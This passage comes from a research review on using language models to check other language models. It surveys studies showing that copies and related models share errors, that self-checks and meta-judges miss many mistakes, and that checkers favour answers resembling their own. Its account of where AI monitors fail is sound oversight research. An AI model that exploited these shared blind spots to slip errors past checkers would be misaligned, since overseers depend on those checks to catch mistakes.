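| Ordinary self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Self-check plus random rejections | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Self-check, then reject if a new answer differs | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

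MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer. On two of the datasets, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, compared with 76% for a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. The ordinary checks ran at a temperature of zero, so there was little random error for a majority vote to remove.

In the five-round loop, MirageCheck reduced the share of initially wrong answers that ever received a false approval from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost exactly where it started, so the better checks prevented the decline but did not improve accuracy. With a different procedure and the same weights, the model caught many of the errors it had missed, so copies need not share every error on every task. But the best version tested still accepted around four in ten wrong answers.

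### Thirty copies making the same estimate

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows more directly how much of a model's error recurs. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. They grouped copies of each model into teams of two to thirty and averaged each team's estimates. In the first round, each copy answered without access to the others' answers.

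They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1 and an estimate a hundred times too low has an error of −2. They then split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = overall bias + item-level error + residual

The overall bias is the model's average error over all questions. The item-level error is how much the model's typical error on a particular question differs from that average, and it recurs on every run. The residual is the remaining error, which varies from run to run.

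Suppose the true answer is one million and three copies estimate 8, 10 and 12 million. Averaging evens out the differences between their estimates, but the result is still ten times the true answer.

For a team of N copies whose residuals are independent, the expected squared error is:

μ² + A + B/N

Here μ is the overall bias, A is the variance of the item-level error across questions, and B is the average variance of the residuals. Only B's contribution to the error shrinks as the team grows. In the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B. With the bias set to zero and A + B set to 1, a single copy has a squared error of 1 and a team of thirty copies has 0.906 + 0.094/30 = 0.909.

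Fortuna and Bertalanič confirmed that the copies are independent on a given question. Each copy's residual was practically uncorrelated with its teammates', with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Eckhardt and Lee's programs also fail independently on any one input, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A developer who found no dependence between runs on a single question could easily conclude, wrongly, that thirty runs provide thirty independent opinions.

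The study's main measure is the average absolute error in orders of magnitude, with each error capped at five. Using thirty copies instead of one reduced this error by a median of 1.7% and by at most 5.4%. If the copies had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. By Kish's formula, the thirty copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

Averaging works better when more of the error is random. On a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, item-level error made up a smaller share, 76%. Averaging thirty copies reduced one model's error by 21.7%, but the median reduction was only 2.1%.

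All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which pulled their answers towards about a million. This tendency accounted for a median of only 17% of the item-level variance in error, and most of the rest was specific to the question.

### Could the answer key be wrong?

If the published answer to a question is wrong, every copy will appear to make the same error. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore looked for questions on which the 15 models roughly agreed but differed from the answer key by a factor of about thirty or more. They found 29 such questions among the 529. Four had a value that one could check independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were poorly defined.

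Removing all 29 reduced the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so such faults are not the main cause. The audit cannot find every fault because it relies on the models agreeing and the discrepancy being large.

### Debate, temperature and mixed teams

Discussion made the copies agree much more but improved their accuracy only slightly. In teams of five, agents saw their teammates' answers and revised their own over two further rounds. The spread of estimates within a team fell by 93%, but the item-level variance changed by only 0.9%. The final error was 2.1% lower than a single copy's, and reaching it took fifteen responses instead of one.

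Even that small gain may not have come from the discussion. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers alone improved by about as much as copies that saw one another's answers. Because of a software fault, some agents saw misread versions of their teammates' numbers, but the result for teams of copies held when Fortuna and Bertalanič excluded the affected teams.

They also tried to make the copies differ more. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers in the four models tested, but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Giving each agent in a mixed team a different estimation method, such as comparing with a known quantity or setting upper and lower bounds, lowered the error by 4.6%, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tried.

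Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of teams made up of only one of those models. But in this selection, choosing the most accurate model helped more than combining models, and none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up only of that model.

These copies made estimates themselves, so the results apply most directly to a checker that solves the problem again and compares answers. They don't show how well the same models would spot a faulty step in someone else's estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič also switched off extended reasoning and limited answer length. The largest model had about 73 billion weights, and most had fewer than 15 billion.

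### Self-correction in larger models

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten larger models carrying out computer tasks by typing commands. For each attempt, they recreated the first complete solution in a fresh environment, ran the official test on it and compared the result with what the model's own checks had found.

The models almost always checked their work, but on average detected only 61% of their wrong solutions. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time. Among five of the models, the stronger ones detected a smaller share of their own errors.

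| Model | First solution correct | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% |

GPT-5.5 is not necessarily a worse checker than the small Qwen3.5-9B, because it made far fewer errors to begin with, and those it did make were probably harder to detect. By these figures, each model produced a wrong first solution and failed to detect it in about a quarter of tasks. GPT-5.5 was much better at repairing the errors it found, and finished with 79% of tasks correct, compared with 27% for Qwen3.5-9B.

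Two other results fit this pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a higher share of their own errors than stronger models did, whose errors were deeper. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that larger models were not consistently better at verifying their own answers.

None of this directly measures how well a fresh copy of a large model would catch the original's mistakes. In the study by Luo and colleagues, each model checked its own solution with its earlier work still in context. A copy without that history might do better. But the models could also run programs and tests, which gave them outside evidence that a copy reading only the finished answer would lack.

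### Three or more levels filled by one model

In meta-judging, a model assesses another judge's evaluation. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the second judge sees the original task, the answers and the first judge's evaluation. The second judge therefore has more information than the first, but it may also accept the first judge's reasoning and repeat its mistake.

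Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had models judge other models' answers, about half of which contained a problem such as harmful advice or a factual error. They then gave each model its own verdict and explanation and told it to correct any errors. The verdicts got worse in nearly all combinations of model and prompt. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o. Because the models saw their earlier reasoning, the test provides little evidence about a copy that judges without seeing it.

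Another level of evaluation can find real errors. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a meta-judge reviewed a first judge's scores for 1,500 travel conversations and lowered 50 of them. Manual inspection confirmed that the meta-judge had found errors the first judge missed, mostly invented facts. The inspection covered only those 50 cases, so it could not show how many errors both judges missed.

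In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used one model for up to three levels of checking. At the first level, the model compared two answers to a question, wrote a critique and gave its own answer. At the second, it did the same with two of those critiques, and at the third with two critiques of critiques. They also ran the procedure with 32 people, randomly assigned to the levels.

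| Stage | People, school mathematics | Gemma 2 9B, hard mathematics | Qwen2.5 14B, hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 66.3% | 22.8% | 31.7% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| Third level | 93.8% | 27.3% | 35.9% |

The people improved a great deal, while the models gained about three percentage points at the first level and less than one at each later level. The comparison is only suggestive, because the people and the models had different questions, and the models' questions were ones they usually got wrong.

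When both inputs to a level were wrong, the models rarely reached the right answer. Gemma did so 13.6% of the time at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. Qwen's rate stayed between 1.1% and 1.6% at every level.

These are small models from 2024. Any claim about three or more levels of copies of a large 2026 model is an extrapolation from experiments with two levels or with small models like these.

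Han gives a theoretical reason to be careful with such extrapolation. In the beta-binomial model Han uses, each new level catches a smaller share of the errors that reach it. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and each check passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 95.3% would be right, so wrong answers would be about twenty times as common among those that passed.

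Extra levels can lower the share of accepted answers that are right if they also reject some right answers. Suppose there are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The first level catches 80 of the wrong answers, the other 20 lie in a blind spot shared by every level, and each level independently rejects 10% of the right answers it sees. After one level, 90 right answers and 20 wrong ones remain, so 82% are right. After five levels, about 59 right answers and the same 20 wrong ones remain, so 75% are right. In Han's terms, a new level helps only if it accepts the remaining right answers more often than the remaining wrong ones.

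Before adding levels, a developer can run a checker several times on known errors to see how correlated its verdicts are. Two verdicts per error are enough to measure this correlation, but predicting how a long chain will behave takes more verdicts. Han adds that the errors must be the model's own, since a checker that does well on artificial mistakes or those from other sources may still miss the ones its copies make.

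## Do more capable models make more similar mistakes, and why?

Instead of having a model checked by a copy of itself, a developer can use another developer's model. How much this helps depends on how often separately built models make the same mistakes. Two large studies from 2025 found considerable overlap in the mistakes of such models, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. If that trend continued, an outside checker would become less useful as models improved, while people would also find it harder to spot errors themselves.

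Among models released up to early 2025, more capable models clearly make more similar mistakes. Part of this trend probably comes from the test questions, however, and the few measurements on newer models are mixed. The studies also provide much more evidence about the size of the overlap than about its causes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues took most of their data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Helm, run at Stanford University, provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

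When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance.

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is the other with image processing added. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An undisclosed common origin or a fault in the data seems more likely than two developers independently producing models with the same errors.

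Kim and colleagues used regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each of several features, to find out which pairs of models agree most. The table gives the effects on agreement when both models are wrong. The last two rows combine the published coefficients for pairs in which both models are one standard deviation (a typical distance) above or below average accuracy.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
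|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |
| Both less accurate than average | −0.4 points | −8.3 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. On Hugging Face, accuracy had a smaller effect, and only among the better models, since pairs with below-average accuracy agreed about as often as average pairs.

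The size of the trend also depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on all questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, and found that two weak models on Hugging Face agreed as much as two strong ones. If errors were independent, agreement on this measure would fall as accuracy rose, so level agreement still means that overlap is growing relative to chance.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. The errors of two typical models had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was higher when both models followed the human ratings closely. This is weaker evidence, because both models' errors are calculated from the same human rating. If that rating is inaccurate,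 both models appear to err in the same direction. The closer the models are to the truth, the larger the share of their apparent error that comes from inaccurate human ratings.

### Overlap in five bands of accuracy

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five bands by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with models from other developers in the same band. On both tests, average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy.

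Using bands avoids comparing models of very different accuracy, which cannot make all the same errors. Excluding pairs of models from the same developer means that a few large families of strong models cannot have produced the trend by themselves.

The rise appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the reasoning tasks, each of which had at most 250 questions. It also appeared when Goel and colleagues used error consistency, computed CAPA from the chosen answers alone, or compared all the models in a band at once. It did not appear with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which was flat and noisy. That measure compares two models' full sets of probabilities without correcting for accuracy.

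All the models in the two studies date from early 2025 or earlier. They include Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Checkers that err like the model they check

Kim and colleagues also tested how overlap affects a checker's verdicts. They took the most accurate model from each developer or architecture and used its answers as the answer key for all the others, as a checker does when it solves a problem itself and compares answers. These checkers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

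Suppose a checker gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both are right on 57 questions and both are wrong on 17, including 10 on which they give the same wrong answer. The checker approves the 67 answers that match its own, 57 right and 10 wrong, so the weaker model scores 67% instead of 60%. If the two swap roles, the same 67 answers match, and the stronger model scores 67% instead of 80%.

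The inflation in this example depends on the two models' errors overlapping. If their errors were independent, both models would be right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8. Even if they gave the same wrong answer on all 8, the weaker model would score only 56%, which is below its true accuracy.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in checkers that judged answers directly. Nine models read free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions and marked each answer correct or incorrect without an answer key. The average correlation between a model's approval rate from a checker and its CAPA with that checker, measured separately on the multiple-choice version of the questions, was 0.84.

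Much of that correlation comes from accuracy, because strong models resemble strong checkers and also deserve more approvals. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the checker. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). A developer therefore can't remove the bias just by preventing models from judging their own answers.

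Overlap in errors also seems to limit what one model can learn from another. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models specialised in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points, and the gain was greater on tasks where the two models' errors had overlapped less. This relationship was weaker but still present after they adjusted for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

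A developer may still do better with more capable models, even though their mistakes overlap more. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank applicants. Firms were most likely to hire the best applicants when they used the latest models from different developers. These models' mistakes overlapped more than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

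### Tempting options

The wording of a test can make better models' errors look more alike. Suppose two models both get a four-option question wrong. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they agree a third of the time. If both can rule out the same wrong option, they agree half the time, and if both can rule out the same two, they always agree. Agreement rises with ability even though the models share only the question.

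Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, found this pattern using purpose-built questions that each described a situation and offered four proverbs, only one of which fitted. The wrong options included one close in meaning to the right answer and one chosen at random from another theme. On the Arabic questions, the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 chose the close option 16.2 percentage points more often than the random one. The smallest version, with 270 million weights, spread its errors evenly.

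They also report that, when models got an Arabic question wrong, an average of 65% of them chose the same wrong option, and they compare this with the 33% expected if the models were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That comparison exaggerates the agreement, because one option usually gets the most picks by chance. About six of the 14 models got a typical Arabic question wrong, and if six models guessed at random among three options, an average of 54% would pick the most popular one.

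A model can favor some answer options without seeing the question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley gave it only the options, it still chose some much more often than others.

Wrong options written by a model may be especially tempting to models. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tested 17 models on 896 questions that each had one wrong option written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. When the models erred, they chose the expert's option 22% of the time and each of the Qwen model's options about 39% of the time. Models from other developers chose the Qwen model's options about as often as Qwen models did. This may affect Goel and colleagues' results, because GPT-4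 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro.

The effect varies between tests. On the visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (2026), models spread their errors roughly evenly across the wrong options, even though the designers included one meant to mislead.

Tempting options also inflate CAPA. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared CAPA with another measure on eight tests and found that CAPA gave higher values, because it assumes that errors are spread evenly. But Goel and colleagues found that error consistency, which does not depend on that assumption, also rises with accuracy, so tempting options cannot explain the whole trend.

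Models also make similar mistakes on questions that have no answer options to choose from. In the Fermi estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected, different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.65 when measured in a way that limited the influence of extreme values. Adjusting for the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones hardly changed it.

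### Hard questions

As models improve, their remaining errors may fall only on the hardest questions, which would also increase overlap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are hard. Two weak models each fail on 90% of the hard questions and 50% of the others, while two strong models each fail on 60% and 2%. Even if the errors are independent within each group of questions, the correlation between the two models' errors (phi) is 0.06 for the weak pair and 0.42 for the strong pair.

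Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain why overlap rises with accuracy by sorting questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Average CAPA was nearly the same across difficulty levels, and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. They averaged the results over all five accuracy bands, so the check does not show whether overlap still rises with accuracy among equally hard questions.

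In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adjusted for difficulty more directly. They tested 18 models from six families. For each pair, they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models failed on it. They estimated how likely each model in the pair was to fail at that difficulty, and counted the joint failures beyond the number expected if the two failed independently, giving more weight to easy questions. When both models failed, the researchers also adjusted for how often the other models chose each wrong option.

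Significant overlap remained after both adjustments. Checkers also tended to judge a model too favourably when they had more of this excess overlap with it. The correlation between excess overlap and overly favourable judgement was about 0.5 on a separate set of MMLU-Pro questions and about 0.45 on a mathematics test.

However, their method will miss the most widespread errors. If all the models share a blind spot, most of them fail on the questions in it, and the method treats those questions as difficult. It can show that two particular models are unusually alike, but it cannot measure what they share with every other model. It also tests whether the errors of two models are dependent, not whether that dependence changes with capability.

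### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key make unrelated models appear to share errors, as copies of one model would, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong on the same questions. The effect grows as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent errors then comes from the key. If two models answered every question correctly, all of their apparent errors would come from the key, and they would share every one.

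For example, suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of questions, both models are always marked wrong on those, and their errors on the rest are independent. The apparent overlap in their errors then rises steeply as the models improve.

| Each model's true error rate | Apparent phi |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 2% | 0.49 |

Bradley found faulty questions in MMLU-Pro by comparing the answers of 37 models. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of these questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Test designers know this pattern from human exams. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) notes that a wrong key or a second defensible answer can concentrate students' errors on one option.

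These seven questions were exceptions among the 160 that all 37 models failed. On most of the others, the models' answers varied more. Bradley concluded that the answer key is usually right, and the audit of the Fermi questions likewise found that faulty reference answers accounted for little of the models' shared error.

Faulty answer keys probably explain little of the 2025 trend on MMLU-Pro, because most of those models made so many real errors. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, got only about half the questions right. Faulty keys are a much more serious concern for a 2026 model that gets more than 90% of a test right.

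The next table shows how the two 2025 studies dealt with each possible distortion.

| Possible distortion | Kim and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate models agree because both are right | Counted only joint errors | Subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy |
| Related models err alike | Adjusted for developer and, where known, architecture | Compared only models from different developers |
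| Some questions are harder | Acknowledged but did not adjust | Compared overlap across levels of difficulty |
| Some wrong options are more tempting | Acknowledged but did not adjust | Found the same trend with error consistency |
| The answer key is sometimes wrong | Did not examine | Did not examine |

### Newer models

The strongest models of mid-2026 still tended to get the same questions wrong. Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average error correlation between models from different families of 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on harder questions from MMLU-Pro. The best model got 7.7% of the easier questions wrong, and 3.3% were missed by all 15 models, so over two fifths of the questions the best model missed were also missed by every other model. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, and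 Chen warns that tests the models have nearly mastered inflate the correlation. The figures describe one group of models and do not show whether overlap rises with capability.

Chen's results also suggest that multiple-choice tests understate how often models all fail together. In a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models tested answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from such questions and asked for free-text answers, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. Without options, models can't succeed by a lucky guess. Both 2025 studies measured the trend mainly on multiple-choice questions, but much of the work that checkers assess has no options.

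Two studies from July 2026 seem to contradict the trend of more capable models making more similar mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation (0.12) between the error scores of the two best, a Claude and a Gemini model. Among the weaker models, the average correlation was 0.90. This contrast rests on a single pair of strong models and a small number of tasks.

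*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. The paper measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of questions both models fail divided by the number that at least one fails. This index falls as models improve, even if their errors are independent. For example, two models that each fail on a random 80% of questions score 0.67, and two that fail on 20% score 0.11. The result is therefore weak evidence about overlap beyond chance, though stronger models also overlapped less with others in a study of AI-written code.

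*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasters share some error because outcomes are uncertain. If two forecasters independently give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both are 40 points too low. Two ideal forecasters with the same information would have identical errors, so this correlation can also rise as forecasters improve.

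These results leave it unclear whether the trend has continued. A better test would compare weaker and stronger 2026 models on open-ended tasks with carefully checked answers and measure overlap separately at each level of difficulty.

### Why chance errors might disappear first

Models' errors could become more alike if progress mainly removed the errors unique to each model. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical study of markets for expert services, assumes this in its model of AI progress but does not establish it. Littlewood had a similar worry about engineered components.

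An experiment by Gorbett and colleagues gives the idea some support. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and compared each model's ordinary yes-or-no answers with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the network's internal activity whether a claim is true. The probes were more accurate. After adjusting the answers so that "true" appeared equally often, they found that pairs of probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of ordinary answers.

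Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in the overlap that independent errors would produce, from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims. Greater accuracy barely reduced the additional overlap due to correlation, which fell from 4.0% to 3.7%. However, the models were the same in both cases, so the experiment is only an analogy for progress from one generation of models to the next.

### Common text, distillation and post-training

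The evidence on causes comes mostly from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. A regression can show that models from one developer make similar mistakes, but not whether the cause is their training text, their design or their post-training. The cleanest test would be to train models that differ in only one of these.

Shared training text is the most obvious possible cause. Developers train on much of the same internet text, so a misconception common there can reach all their models. A small comparison by Goel and colleagues bears on this. The developer of the Falcon3 models built one version as a transformer, the standard design for language models, and another with a different design called Mamba. Goel and colleagues compared these with each other and with two transformers of similar size and accuracy from other developers. The table gives the CAPA of each pair.

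| Pair | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Among the base models, the two Falcon3 models overlapped most despite their different architectures. This fits the view that training text matters more than architecture, though a handful of pairs is too few to settle the question. The result still suggests that a developer will not gain much independence just by choosing a checker with an unusual architecture.

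Post-training increased the overlap in every pair. Afterward, the Falcon3 transformer overlapped more with the Llama and Mistral models than with its sibling. Across the full set of models, overlap also rose more steeply with accuracy among post-trained models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar example instructions and answers.

This comparison comes closest to causal evidence in the study, because it uses versions of the same models before and after a change. But the increase could have another explanation. Post-training can make a model put more of its probability on its preferred option, which raises CAPA even if neither model changes its preferred answer. Repeating the comparison with only the chosen answers would show how much of the increase comes from changes in those answers.

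Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, is a third possible cause. Kuai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wadhwa and others showing that a distilled model's outputs often contain recognisable traces of its teacher. If several developers train on the outputs of one popular model, their models could all inherit its mistakes. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer partly to avoid this effect, but that does not exclude distillation between companies. A regression cannot adjust for it either when developers do not disclose which models' outputs they trained on.

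Models also resemble one another on tasks that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that models from different developers often gave very similar responses. Many compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. Kim and colleagues cite a similar 2025 finding by Wenger and Kenett that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

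This similarity supports the idea that training gives models common habits, because neither hard questions nor faulty answer keys can explain it. It does not show which part of training is responsible. Using a popular metaphor is not an error, so such results do not measure how often two checkers would approve the same wrong output.

### Converging internal representations

A more general explanation, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), is that models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a network produces for an input, and two networks have similar representations if they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of different image models were converging, and that better language models had representations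 more similar to those of image models. They argued that networks trained on different data are approaching a common statistical model of reality.

This convergence would not by itself make errors more similar. If models converged on an accurate picture of the world, they would agree on right answers and have fewer errors to share. Convergence produces shared errors only where the models' shared picture is wrong, for instance because the available text is misleading or incomplete. Goel and colleagues cite the hypothesis as a reason to ask whether mistakes converge too, but they measured only the models' answers.

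Later work has found that the similarity is considerable but incomplete. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary of features (recurring patterns of internal activity) for four language models. In 88 of 90 cases, the same description of a feature fitted all four models, and strengthening a feature pushed every model towards the same concept. But the models could use the same information differently when predicting text. Two models could therefore represent a problem in much the same way and still make different mistakes.

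The probes that Gorbett and colleagues trained link internal activity to errors more directly. The average correlation between different models was 0.28 for the errors of the main type of probe, about the same as the 0.25 for the models' answers. One might expect the probes' correlation to be lower if the models reached the same wrong answers by unrelated internal routes. Gorbett and colleagues trained both probes in a pair on the same labelled claims, which could have made their errors more alike, but training them on separate halves of the data left the probes' correlation almost unchanged.

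## Do checkers from other model families restore independence?

A checker from another model family usually catches more of a model's mistakes than a copy of that model does, but the two models' errors are still far from independent. Even panels drawn from seven or more families have been only about as informative as two to two and a half independent votes. Whether another family's model is the better checker also depends on how accurate it is and how many correct outputs it rejects.

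### Checking across families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence in favour of outside checkers. The study had 37 open-weight models check their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. It used nine sets of problems, from Sudoku and school mathematics to specialist science questions. Each checker received the question and the proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

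Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a checker with a quantity they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The measure describes a system in which one model, the solver, keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. Suppose 60 of a solver's 100 answers are right. A checker that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones lets through 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. A copy of the solver that accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones lets through 57 right and 28 wrong, so 67% are right, a gain of only 7 points.

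A checker's accuracy can hide this difference. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero.

To test the measure, Lu and colleagues ran the full loop, with up to ten attempts per problem, for 144 combinations of solver and checker. Combinations with a higher calculated gain improved more in practice. The calculated gain is an upper limit, because new attempts cannot help with a problem the solver gets wrong every time.

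Gains from checking were smallest when models checked themselves, somewhat larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. As models got better at solving the problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The strongest models therefore gained almost nothing from checking themselves, although they were the most useful checkers for other families.

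Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Any error left in a Qwen3 answer has probably survived one check by the same model, so a second check by that model is unlikely to catch it.

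Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Lu and colleagues measured this similarity by converting each model's written solutions into lists of numbers that capture their content, then comparing the lists for each pair of models. When the solver and checker came from different families, verifier gain fell clearly as similarity rose. Gains within families were too small to show a strong trend.

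Differences in difficulty probably explain part of the pattern. A strong model's own errors are mostly on hard questions, while the errors it sees from other families include many that weaker models made on easy ones. A strong model also has less room to improve, since a solver that is right 90% of the time cannot gain more than ten percentage points. The averages in the study don't adjust for either effect. But difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models that Jin and colleagues tested were more lenient towards their own errors even after adjustment for how convincing the errors were.

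The study may have understated the advantage of outside checkers because it defined families narrowly. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba made both. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model. Many of the "cross-family" pairs were therefore related models. All the models had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, and none was a leading commercial model.

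Checkers helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. They helped less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as finding it. An outside checker can help with those only if it has knowledge the solver lacks.

### A second reviewer for software and documents

A small experiment with newer models suggests the same thing. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for the errors.

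Two reviews by fresh copies together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a copy and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did better because its members' findings overlapped less. Of the errors that at least one reviewer in a pair found, both found 52% when the reviewers were copies, and between 37% and 46% when they came from different developers.

The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Its advantage over two copies may therefore come partly from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer, as well as from its being a different model. The smallest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a copy.

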